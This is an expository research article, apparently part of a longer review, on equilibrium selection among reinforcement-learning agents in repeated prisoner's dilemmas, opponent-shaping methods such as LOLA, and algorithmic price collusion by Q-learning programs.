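Random moves affect the two cooperative equilibria very differently. Suppose each agent moves at random in 10% of rounds. Half of those moves match what the agent would have done anyway, so it departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds.

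If both agents use grim trigger, one departure by either ends mutual cooperation, which happens about once in ten rounds. Cooperation resumes only when both depart in the same round, about once in 400, so both cooperate only 2.5% of the time. Two agents using win-stay, lose-shift usually return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, and both cooperate 82% of the time.

Grim trigger almost never appeared in the simulations, although p* and the risk-dominance threshold both assume that cooperators use it. The main competing strategies were win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect.

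Meylahn and Schäfer predict where agents will spend more time by comparing how easily they leave each equilibrium. An agent changes strategy when errors in its estimates reverse the ranking of its two actions in some situation. A reversal is most likely where the two actions' values are closest, so they measure how secure an equilibrium is by the smallest gap between these values. They predict that agents will spend more time in the equilibrium where this gap is larger.

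When exploration is very rare, cooperating once against a permanent defector loses P − S and changes nothing afterwards, so the gap under always-defect is P − S in every situation.

Now suppose both agents use win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated. If an agent cooperates again, it gets R in this round and R in the next. If it defects, it gets T now and P in the next round, while both players defect. After that, both paths return to mutual cooperation. The value of cooperating exceeds the value of defecting by

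R + δR − T − δP = δ(R−P) − (T−R).

The gap is the same after mutual defection, since win-stay, lose-shift treats the two situations alike. It is larger after the players' moves have differed, so the expression above is the smallest gap. Win-stay, lose-shift is the more secure equilibrium if

δ(R−P) − (T−R) > P − S,

which gives

δ > (T+P−R−S)/(R−P).

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the gap is 1.25 points for cooperation and 13 points for defection, so it takes much smaller errors to end cooperation than to end defection.

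With an exploration rate of ε, the boundary becomes

δ > 2(T+P−R−S) / {(1−ε) × [2(R−P) − ε(T+R−P−S)]}.

More exploration raises the required δ. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula.

The argument is a heuristic. How long agents stay in an equilibrium depends on both the size of the fluctuations in their estimates and the gap those fluctuations have to overcome. Meylahn and Schäfer compare only the gaps, on the grounds that the exploration rate is the same everywhere, though they acknowledge that the fluctuations also depend on the payoffs. They also reason as if agents were always in an equilibrium, although agents spend some of their time outside equilibria.

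### A stricter version of risk dominance

Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary requires a higher δ than the risk-dominance threshold, (T+P−R−S)/(T−S). The two have the same numerator, but the boundary has a smaller denominator because R − P is always less than T − S. Meylahn and Schäfer do not make this comparison, so it is new here.

| Reward | Risk-dominance threshold | Boundary, very rare exploration | Boundary, ε = 0.1 |
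|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32 | 0.82 | 4.43 | 7.25 |
| R = 40 | 0.61 | 1.53 | 2.07 |
| R = 48 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Since δ can't exceed 1, the boundary predicts that defection will dominate at R = 32 and R = 40 however patient the agents are. At R = 48, it predicts that cooperation will dominate if δ is above 0.65, and this threshold rises to 0.84 when agents explore in 10% of rounds.

The reason for the difference is clearer if both conditions are written in terms of gains and losses. Cooperation is risk-dominant when

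(T−R) + (P−S) ≤ (R−P) × δ/(1−δ),

and win-stay, lose-shift is more secure than always-defect when

(T−R) + (P−S) < (R−P) × δ.

The two conditions have the same left-hand side. Their right-hand sides differ because defection ends cooperation in every later round under grim trigger, but for only one round under win-stay, lose-shift. The boundary is therefore the risk-dominance condition with punishment shortened to a single round.

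When exploration is very rare, both conditions depend on the payoffs only through the ratio (R−P)/(T−S), the gain from mutual cooperation relative to the full range of payoffs. Cooperation is risk-dominant if this ratio is above 1 − δ, and passes the stricter test if it is above 1/(1+δ). At δ = 0.75, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.57, and the ratios for the three rewards are 0.18, 0.39 and 0.61. The two measures always rank games with the same δ in the same order, but they differ in how favourable a game must be before agents cooperate.

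Patience also affects the two tests differently. As δ approaches 1, cooperation becomes risk-dominant in any prisoner's dilemma, but the stricter test still requires the gain from cooperation to exceed half the payoff range. With T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, the reward must be above 44.

### Testing the boundary

Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They set T = 1 and S = 0, varied P from 0.025 to 0.5 and R from 0.525 to 0.975, and used four values of δ between 0.55 and 0.85. The three rewards in the table above fall within this range when rescaled. The learning and exploration rates were each 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. For each combination, they ran ten pairs of programs from different starting estimates for 200 million rounds each.

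They scored the boundary with a statistic called macro F1. It combines precision, the share of a rule's predictions of an outcome that are right, with recall, the share of actual cases of that outcome that the rule catches. The F1 score for an outcome is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for the two outcomes, here cooperation and defection. A perfect rule scores 1. A rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5, even if that answer is usually right.

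The score depends on what counts as cooperation.

| A combination counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Agents mostly use cooperative strategies | about 0.92 |
| Mutual defection takes up less than half of rounds | about 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation takes up at least half of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation is more than half as frequent as it would be between two win-stay, lose-shift players | 0.7 to 0.9 |

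For the first row, Meylahn and Schäfer counted three strategies as cooperative: win-stay, lose-shift; always cooperate; and what they call anti-grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual defection. They compared the time agents spent in these with the time spent in always-defect and grim trigger. In all five cases both agents use the same strategy, and together these cases took up between 77% and 90% of the time on average, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

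The boundary predicts when agents stop mostly defecting much better than it predicts when they mostly cooperate. Near and above the boundary, one agent often cooperates while the other defects. Exploration also directly limits mutual cooperation. At an exploration rate of 0.2, even two agents that always used win-stay, lose-shift would both cooperate in only 67% of rounds. The fourth definition partly allows for this.

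Meylahn and Schäfer compared their boundary with a rule that always gives the same answer and with versions of the boundary shifted in R, P or δ. The unshifted boundary scored at or near the maximum, and scores fell as the shift grew. They did not compare the boundary with risk dominance.

Their results nevertheless imply that risk dominance would have predicted badly. With δ = 0.75 and an exploration rate of 0.1, cooperation is risk-dominant but the boundary predicts defection in 234 of the 380 combinations of R and P in the simulations. When the learning rate was also 0.1, at least 93% of the boundary's predictions of defection, pooled over all four values of δ, were right, so risk dominance must have been wrong in most of those 234 games. Schaefer had already found, with learning and exploration rates of 0.01, that the line p* = 0.5 matched the onset of cooperation less well than his kinetic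 measure did.

The boundary also predicts outcomes better than risk dominance in the twelve games that Kasberger and colleagues gave to programs with fading exploration. With ε set to zero, it predicts cooperation at R = 48 with δ of 0.75 or more, and defection everywhere else. This is correct for ten of the twelve games in both the baseline and high-exploration settings, compared with six for risk dominance. It is wrong at R = 48 with δ = 0.75, where the programs mostly defected, and at R = 40 with δ = 0.95, where they mostly cooperated. A cut-off in p* classified all twelve games correctly, but only because it was fitted to the results, while the boundary has no parameters to fit.

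The main test was fairly narrow, covering only pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory and δ no higher than 0.85. At higher δ, the share of time in each strategy often had not settled after 200 million rounds. The same problem arises at low learning and exploration rates. The score fell to 0.85 when both rates were 0.05 and to 0.82 when both were 0.025. For slow or patient learners, the starting point can still matter after hundreds of millions of rounds, so learning basins remain relevant over any realistic period.

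### When noise helps cooperation

An agent that learns from a limited number of rounds has noisy estimates even if its partner's strategy stays fixed. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured the effect of this noise. Their agents use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. It values the next situation by averaging over the actions the agent might take there, including exploratory ones, instead of using only the value of the best action.

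They first removed the noise by giving agents exact averages, as if each update used infinitely many rounds. At δ = 0.99, the agents reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40% to 50% of random starting estimates, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

They then had agents learn from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with strategies fixed within each batch. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%, about twice the best result without noise. The shares using always-defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell. This pattern suggests that pairs escaped from those two equilibria more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift, and Barfuss and Meylahn interpret it the same way.

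The value gaps support this interpretation. They come from two games with R = 1 and P = 0, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 and the other with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the formula from Meylahn and Schäfer gives a boundary of δ = 0.90 for the first game and 0.63 for the second. Win-stay, lose-shift was the more secure equilibrium in both games at δ = 0.99.

Noise lets agents leave every equilibrium, and they accumulate in the ones that are hardest to leave. It therefore need not favour cooperation. At R = 40 with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, the same reasoning implies that noise should move agents towards defection.

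More noise did not always produce more cooperation. Changing the batch size, which changes the amount of noise, had no consistent effect across the settings Barfuss and Meylahn tried. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while a rate of 0.03 made learning slower. High levels of cooperation also took many rounds to reach, around 100,000 for batch learners and around a million for agents that updated after every round.

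### Cooperation without memory

For agents without memory, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that such agents can still cooperate much of the time, even with constant exploration.

In their game, two players each have $2 and choose whether to put it into a common pool (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Two cooperators get 2g each, and two defectors keep $2 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets g and the defector gets 2 + g. Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

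When g = 1.8, two cooperating agents each earn 3.6 a round. Each occasionally defects to explore, earns 3.8, and raises its estimate for defecting. Eventually one agent's estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating, and it switches. The other now earns only 1.8 by cooperating, so it soon switches too.

Both agents then earn 2 a round, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they update them nearly every round. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it barely change and still reflect the time when both cooperated. Defecting soon looks worse than cooperating to both agents at about the same time, so they return to cooperation together and the cycle repeats.

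Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on both moves, so their estimates rise and fall together. Neither agent often cooperates while the other defects, so each has little chance to learn how bad that outcome is for it.

To analyse the cycle, they replaced the random updates with their averages, as is appropriate when the learning rate is very small, and assumed that the two agents start with identical estimates. A cooperative outcome then exists if the exploration rate is below

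1 − √((2−g)/g).

One passage in the paper reverses the condition. Agents also need suitable starting estimates, because mutual defection is always another possible outcome. The table gives this limit and the share of time that agents prefer to cooperate at an exploration rate of 0.1, as implied by the paper's formula.

| g | Highest exploration rate that allows cooperation | Time cooperating at ε = 0.1 |
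|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

At the highest exploration rate that allows cooperation, the share is 50%. The discount factor does not appear in the condition, so the theory allows cooperation even between agents that give no weight to the future.

Agents can therefore cooperate without a cooperative equilibrium, as in the pricing simulations by Asker and colleagues, although Kasberger and colleagues concluded that their own programs needed one. The agents cooperate here because they keep recreating errors in their estimates. This cooperation depends on agents updating only their estimate for the action they took. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents that learn equally fast about every action come to defect.

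### When exploration becomes very rare

Xu and Zhao reach the opposite conclusion about memoryless agents in the long run. They keep the learning rate fixed and consider ever smaller constant exploration rates. As the exploration rate approaches zero, the share of time agents spend in any outcome other than mutual defection also approaches zero, so only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

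The proof relies on counting how many agents have to explore at once. A series of explorations by one agent at a time can move the pair from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Once the estimates have settled there, a lone cooperator earns only S, so both agents have to explore in the same round before either sees any benefit from cooperating. At an exploration rate of 0.01, at least one agent explores a move other than its usual one about every 100 rounds, and both do so together about every 40,000. At a rate of 0.0001, the intervals are 10,000 rounds and 400 million. As exploration becomes rarer, leaving defection therefore becomes harder relative to leaving cooperation.

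The two papers disagree because they take different limits. If the learning rate is tiny, each agent explores many times before its estimates change much, so two agents that start alike stay alike. If exploration is rare and the learning rate is not tiny, the agents explore one at a time and each exploration changes only some of the estimates. The agents' estimates then diverge and are no longer coupled.

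Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions in the same game. Cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for values of g up to 1.6, although the theory implies that less exploration should increase it. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 also reduced cooperation over that range, when it should have made no difference. With exploration at 0.00001, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 meant that cooperation appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more, even though this change should have brought the simulations closer to the theory.

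Even agents that are certain to end up defecting may take an extremely long time to get there. Exploration can also move a pair away from defection. When an agent tries a poor action, its new estimate of that action's value includes the discounted value of its best action, which can make the poor action look better than it is. Xu and Zhao approximate the process as a random walk in which each exploration moves the pair one step closer to defection with probability p or one step further away with probability q.

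Suppose a pair starts 20 steps from defection and can't move any further away. If each exploration moves the pair a step toward defection with probability p = 0.3 and a step away with probability q = 0.2, it reaches defection after 180 explorations on average. If the two probabilities are swapped, it takes about 99,500. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting shrinks as g approaches 2. Steps away from defection then matter more, so cooperation lasts longer. In a simulation of ordinary length, this slow decline could easily look like stable cooperation. With very rare exploration and a learning rate of 0.005, pairs ended up defecting even at g = 1.87.

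Whether agents learn to defect in the limit also depends on how they explore. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived an exact condition on the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether memoryless agents learn to cooperate or defect as they stop experimenting. Xu and Zhao's result covers agents that choose a random action at a roughly fixed rate, however bad that action looks. Under another common method, Boltzmann exploration, the probability of trying an inferior action falls exponentially with how far its estimated value is below the best action's. A cooperating agent with a very low estimate for defecting will therefore almost never defect. According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov showed that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under this method, even though the agents have no memory and cannot punish a defector.

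## Learning rules that change which equilibrium is reached

Researchers have built learners that deliberately influence how their partners learn. If these learners reach a different outcome from learners using another rule in the same game, no measure calculated only from T, R, P, S and δ can predict both outcomes.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of programs on a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and δ = 0.96. Here δ is well above the risk-dominance threshold of 0.67 and p* is only 0.04, so both measures strongly favour cooperation. Pairs of ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff from mutual defection. Pairs that took each other's learning into account ended up averaging −1.06, close to the payoff from mutual cooperation.

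### Why ordinary policy-gradient learners defect

The ordinary learners in this experiment used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a learner's strategy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, as a Q-learner does. The strategy was a list of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At each step, the learner calculated how a small change in each probability would affect its expected payoff if the partner's strategy stayed fixed, then moved the probabilities slightly in the direction that raised that payoff.

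With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability r after the learner cooperates and q after it defects. By cooperating, the learner loses 1 point now and gains 2δ(r − q) in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if r − q is above 0.52. If r and q were drawn at random between 0 and 1, this would happen about 11% of the time. Most learners therefore start by becoming less cooperative.

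Learners that treat their partner's strategy as fixed also have little reason to start reciprocating. A learner loses 1 point each time it rewards its partner's cooperation. The partner may learn to cooperate more as a result, but these learners don't account for this benefit.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, puts the missing benefit back. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary policy-gradient step, and tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step. If x is a number in its own strategy and y a number in its partner's, it changes x in proportion to

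∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y.

V₁ and V₂ are the two expected payoffs, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the correction, which multiplies the agent's gain from a rise in y by the effect of x on the partner's incentive to raise y.

For example, let y be the partner's probability of cooperating, and let x be how much more likely the agent is to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after it defects. Suppose there is no discounting and learning starts from x = 0 and y = 0.5. Raising x makes the agent cooperate more often, which loses it 0.5 points a round per unit of x, so an ordinary learner has no reason to raise it. But the partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent, and each unit of x raises the partner's incentive to cooperate by 2 points. The correction is therefore 4η, which exceeds the 0.5-point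 loss if η is above 0.125, and the agent then starts to reciprocate.

The LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat about 81% of the time. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium strategy at this δ, so the correction can keep agents at a point that ordinary learning would leave, as well as select among the game's equilibria.

Later work has addressed several weaknesses of LOLA. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that M-FOS avoids this by treating influence over the partner's learning as a separate long-term problem. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Advantage Alignment extends the approach to more than two agents.

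LOLA also needs to know its partner's payoffs and to know or estimate its partner's strategy. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using machine learning to find the learning rule, called DUOS. Once trained, DUOS uses only its own payoffs and the moves in its own matches.

The test used payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. DUOS and an ordinary policy-gradient learner each began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When DUOS used its final strategy from the start, without learning, its partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its strategy during learning.

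Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, were cooperating in 99.8% of rounds by the end, partly because of how they were trained. In 40% of training, DUOS played a copy of itself, and Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs. This rewarded joint success directly, so the result doesn't show that self-interest alone would lead to cooperation.

### Entering the cooperative basin

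Corrections of this kind can also enlarge the learning basin of cooperation. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied this effect in Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that looks several learning steps ahead. They split its update into three parts:

- the ordinary policy gradient;
- an own-learning part, which reflects how the agent's current strategy affects its own later learning;
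- a peer-learning part, which reflects how the agent's current strategy affects the other agents' later learning.

At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own strategy, and the first two parts are zero. The peer-learning part usually isn't, because an agent could still gain if the others changed their strategies.

Their main theorem is about strategies close to a target equilibrium. Suppose ordinary learning pulls agents back towards the target with strength μ. It is then guaranteed to get there from any starting point within a distance of μ/(2L), where L measures how quickly the pull changes from place to place. Now add a correction with weight λ. If the correction also pulls inwards from every direction, with strength μ_M, the guaranteed distance becomes

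(μ + λμ_M)/(2L).

The local alignment condition requires μ_M to be positive. If it is, and enough starting points lie in the added area, the agents should be more likely to enter the target's basin.

However, the update doesn't specify cooperation as the target. If the correction also pulled towards mutual defection, the guaranteed region around defection would grow too. Nor does a larger guaranteed region prove that more runs will reach the target, because ordinary learning can also reach it from outside its own guaranteed region. The evidence that cooperation becomes more likely therefore comes mainly from the experiments. The table shows the share of 100 runs that ended in cooperation.

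| Parts of the update used | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the peer-learning part, and the own-learning part had no effect by itself. On a grid of 441 starting points in the stag hunt, the full update changed 72 from mostly failing to mostly succeeding and changed none in the opposite direction. Most of these 72 were near the boundary between the two basins. Giving ordinary learners larger steps made no difference.

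With the payoffs unchanged, increasing the weight of the correction from 0 to 5 raised the cooperative share in the stag hunt from 29.8% to 62.8%.

The peer-learning part doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on moves the point where learning stops. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore suggest switching it off once agents have entered the right basin. They proved that ordinary learning then converges to the original equilibrium, provided the agents are inside the region where the guarantee holds and stay there. Switching it off did no visible harm in the stag hunt, where 42.5% of runs cooperated with this schedule and 41.25% with the peer-learning part left on.

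They found that the first correction usually pointed towards cooperation, but they did not measure μ_M itself. The results also did not carry over well to neural networks. In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every network ended up defecting, with or without the correction. In a cooking game that requires teamwork, the peer-learning version had the highest average score, but only because one of its 25 runs succeeded.

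### Players who explore less when they are satisfied

Changing when players explore can also influence which equilibrium they reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses a model in which players form beliefs about each other and learn over long periods called epochs.

1. During an epoch, each player keeps to a strategy that is close to a best reply to her belief about the others.
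2. At the end, she may test whether the moves she observed fit that belief.
3. If the belief fails the test, she draws a new one at random. If it passes, she usually keeps it, but with probability ξ^f(V) she draws a new one anyway.
4. She then switches to a near-best reply to her new belief, if she has one.

In the learning rule Wang and Wu studied, a player explores less when she expects a higher total discounted payoff, V. How much she explores depends on f(V), where f is a function that increases with V, and on ξ, a number between 0 and 1. Wang and Wu proved that as ξ approaches zero, the only outcomes that last are approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the players is as high as possible. If all players have the same f, these are the equilibria that are best for the worst-off player.

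To see why, suppose T = 50, R = 40, P = 25, S = 12 and ξ = 0.01, and let f(V) be a player's average payoff per round divided by 10.

| Equilibrium | Average payoffs | Worst-off player's chance of exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 25 and 25 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One always cooperates, the other defects every third round | 31 and 43 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Both cooperate | 40 and 40 | 1 in 100 million |

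One player's exploration can break up any of these equilibria. By assumption, she can always draw a belief that conflicts with what the others are doing and leads her to play in a way nobody expected. Players who then test their own beliefs are likely to reject them and draw new ones, and any equilibrium may follow. How much time players spend in an equilibrium overall therefore depends on how long it lasts once reached, and the player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to end it. As ξ shrinks, the differences in the last column grow without limit.

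In the models of rare mistakes that support risk dominance, players end up in the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave. Here, every equilibrium takes only one exploration to leave, but satisfied players explore less. If their replies are close enough to exact best replies, these learners should end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma whenever their memory and patience allow a cooperative equilibrium, however low S is. The existence threshold, rather than p*, would then predict whether they cooperate.

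Wang and Wu apply the theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, where higher total output lowers the price. They call an outcome collusive if even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm makes in the one-shot competitive equilibrium. Every long-run outcome is collusive under these main assumptions:

- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than the competitive equilibrium does.
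- Firms are patient and remember enough rounds for punishment to outweigh the gain from cheating.
- Everyone sees a sufficiently accurate signal of each firm's output.
- All firms use the same f, reply almost optimally to their beliefs, and make test errors much less often than they explore.

For example, suppose two firms have no costs, produce whole units and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the competitive equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If each produced 3, they would earn 18. A firm that cheated by producing 4 would earn 20 once. If both firms then produced 4 for two rounds as punishment, the cheater would lose 2 in each round, so firms that remember two rounds can deter cheating if δ is above 0.62. Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium, but it doesn't last, because both firms earn less from it and so explore more.

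When firms are identical, their long-run profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible when all firms produce the same amount. Longer memory also never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit, because firms can still use any strategy that needs less memory.

This collusion is inevitable only if the firms start and end their epochs together, know how profits depend on everyone's output, and repeatedly restart from a blank history. The result also describes the limit as exploration becomes very rare, and each epoch must be long enough for reliable tests, so the firms could take an extremely long time to reach the predicted outcome.

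The function f can differ between players. A player whose f is lower at the same payoff explores more readily, which can make learning more likely to reach equilibria where her payoff is higher. A firm might therefore want a program that explores more readily than its competitors' programs do at the same payoff.

### Would a self-interested designer choose a cooperative learner?

Someone who chooses a learning program for her own profit may prefer one that exploits cooperative partners, in which case learners designed to reach cooperation might never be used. Foerster and colleagues' results provide initial evidence on this problem. The table shows the average payoff per round to the player named in the first column.

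| Own learning rule | Partner uses ordinary learning | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than ordinary learning whether the partner uses LOLA or ordinary learning, so a self-interested designer would choose it. A more elaborate version that assumes its partner uses LOLA earned only −1.17 against LOLA. Foerster and colleagues left open whether other methods could exploit LOLA.

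Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studied two designers who each choose only the constant exploration rate of a Q-learner without memory and receive the learner's long-run average payoff. He proved that in every equilibrium of this choice, both designers earn more than they would from mutual defection.

The proof depends on how much a program earns if it never explores. If its partner does explore, both eventually learn to defect, but the partner still sometimes cooperates by chance. With the payoffs used above and a partner that explores in 10% of rounds, the program that never explores earns 26.25 a round and its partner earns 24.35. A designer who expected to earn 25 (the payoff from mutual defection) or less against an exploring partner could therefore do better by switching exploration off. If neither program explores, they settle into cooperation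 from some starting estimates and earn at least 25 from all others, so on average both earn more than 25.

The theorem guarantees only that both earn more than 25, which they could do with very little cooperation. In simulations of a pricing game, Conjeaud found a second equilibrium in which both programs explore more than would be best for them jointly. A program that explores more learns sooner that defecting is more profitable, and can exploit its partner until the partner learns this too. Designers' self-interest therefore reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it.

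Designers could also build in a preference for cooperation. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) models a Q-learner without memory that cooperates if its estimated value of cooperating plus a bias b exceeds its estimated value of defecting. Each designer chooses b to maximise her own payoff. Simulations of 10,000 rounds with T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1, S = −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 gave these results.

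| First player's bias | Second player's bias | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

Without a bias, the programs spend long periods defecting, and they usually stop only if both happen to try cooperating at the same time. A small bias prevents many of these periods. It benefits a designer even if the partner has none, although the partner gains more. A large bias hurts the designer because the partner learns to exploit it.

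It is an equilibrium for both players to have a bias of 0.04, or for both to have a bias of 0.06, so self-interested designers would choose cooperative programs here. The exact equilibria are less certain, because some of the payoff differences supporting them are as small as 0.01. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the equilibrium biases were 0.02 and 0.04.

In another game, Compte raised the sucker payoff, S, to 0.5 and left the other payoffs unchanged. Over 100,000 rounds, having no bias was then the only equilibrium, but the programs no longer needed a bias to cooperate. Their average payoff without one was 1.83, which requires both to have cooperated in at least 66% of rounds. At S = −0.5, the corresponding figure was 20%. These learners therefore responded strongly to S, which affects p* but not the existence threshold.

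When Compte reduced the learning rate to 0.1 at S = −0.5, there were two equilibria, one in which neither designer added a bias and one in which both chose 0.06. Without a bias, the programs never escaped from defection, and each earned 1.002. With both biases at 0.06, each earned 1.901. If only one designer adopted this bias, she would earn 0.982 and the other would earn 1.024.

Choosing a learning rule is then itself a stag hunt, so the reasoning behind p* applies. Adopting the bias lowers a designer's payoff by 0.02 if the other designer does not adopt it and raises it by 0.877 if she does, so it is worthwhile if there is at least a 2% chance that she will.

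## Pricing games and language-model agents

Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma with more than two moves. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Many later studies use the same market.

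### Measuring cooperation with many prices

In that market, each product costs $1 to make, and customers buy one of the two products or nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of customers is

exp((2−p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2−p₁)/0.25) + exp((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The competitive price is $1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge $1.92, the monopoly price. Researchers measure cooperation by where profits fall between these two cases:

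(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The score is 0 at competitive prices and 1 at monopoly prices. Random pricing scores 0.38 in the version of the market used in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), so a positive score doesn't by itself show that programs have learned to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues also varied δ and the number of firms. According to Kasberger and colleagues, collusion rose with δ when δ was already fairly high, but did not rise steadily across the full range. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2022) notes that prices fell as the number of firms grew.

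To calculate p*, we have to reduce the market to two prices. If sellers could charge only $1.92 or $1.47, their profits per potential customer would be T = 0.368, R = 0.337, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118. At δ = 0.95, p* would be about 0.05, so cooperation would carry little risk. But p* depends on which price counts as defection.

Punishment is also harder to recognise in pricing games than in the dilemma. A standard test forces one program to cut its price and records whether the other cuts its price too. But a seller that maximises only its current-round profit will often also cut its price in response. Arslan and colleagues calculated how such a seller would respond and found that this response accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in three of the four settings where the rival could see the cut.

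### Why pricing programs can outdo people

Werner compared people and Q-learning programs in a simpler market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is no more than 4. Sellers have no costs, choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and split the customers if they tie for the lowest price. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. δ was 0.95 for both people and programs.

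| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.61 |
| One person, one program | 2.48 |
| Two programs | 3.98 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

Two programs came very close to the monopoly price, while two people did not. This result and the finding that Q-learners cooperate less than people in most dilemma games can both be true for several reasons, although they seem to conflict.

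This market is unusually favourable to cooperation. If defecting means charging 1 from the start, p* is about 0.02 with two sellers, lower than in any of the twelve dilemma games that Kasberger and colleagues studied. If it means charging 3 in every round, p* is 0.15. In the two of those games with the lowest p*, their high-exploration programs cooperated more than people did.

Second, Werner tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule for each market size and chose the one that scored best on a measure combining profit with how close the programs were to best replies. The exploration rate of the chosen duopoly programs took about 69 million rounds to fall to one half, compared with about 65,000 in the high-exploration setting of the dilemma experiment. This selection does not fully explain the high prices, because the average price across all 10,000 combinations was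 3.51, still well above what people charged.

Third, the people had little practice. They played three repeated games, lasting 25, 17 and 11 rounds, and the averages in the table include their first attempts, while the programs' prices were measured after training. With three sellers, the programs charged more than people in the first two games, but by the third game the difference was not significant.

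### A third seller

Adding a third seller reduced the programs' average price from 3.98 to 2.26, a larger drop than we would expect from either the existence threshold or p*. The existence threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.63, still far below 0.95. If a seller treats the other two as independent, p* rises to about 0.14, which is still low.

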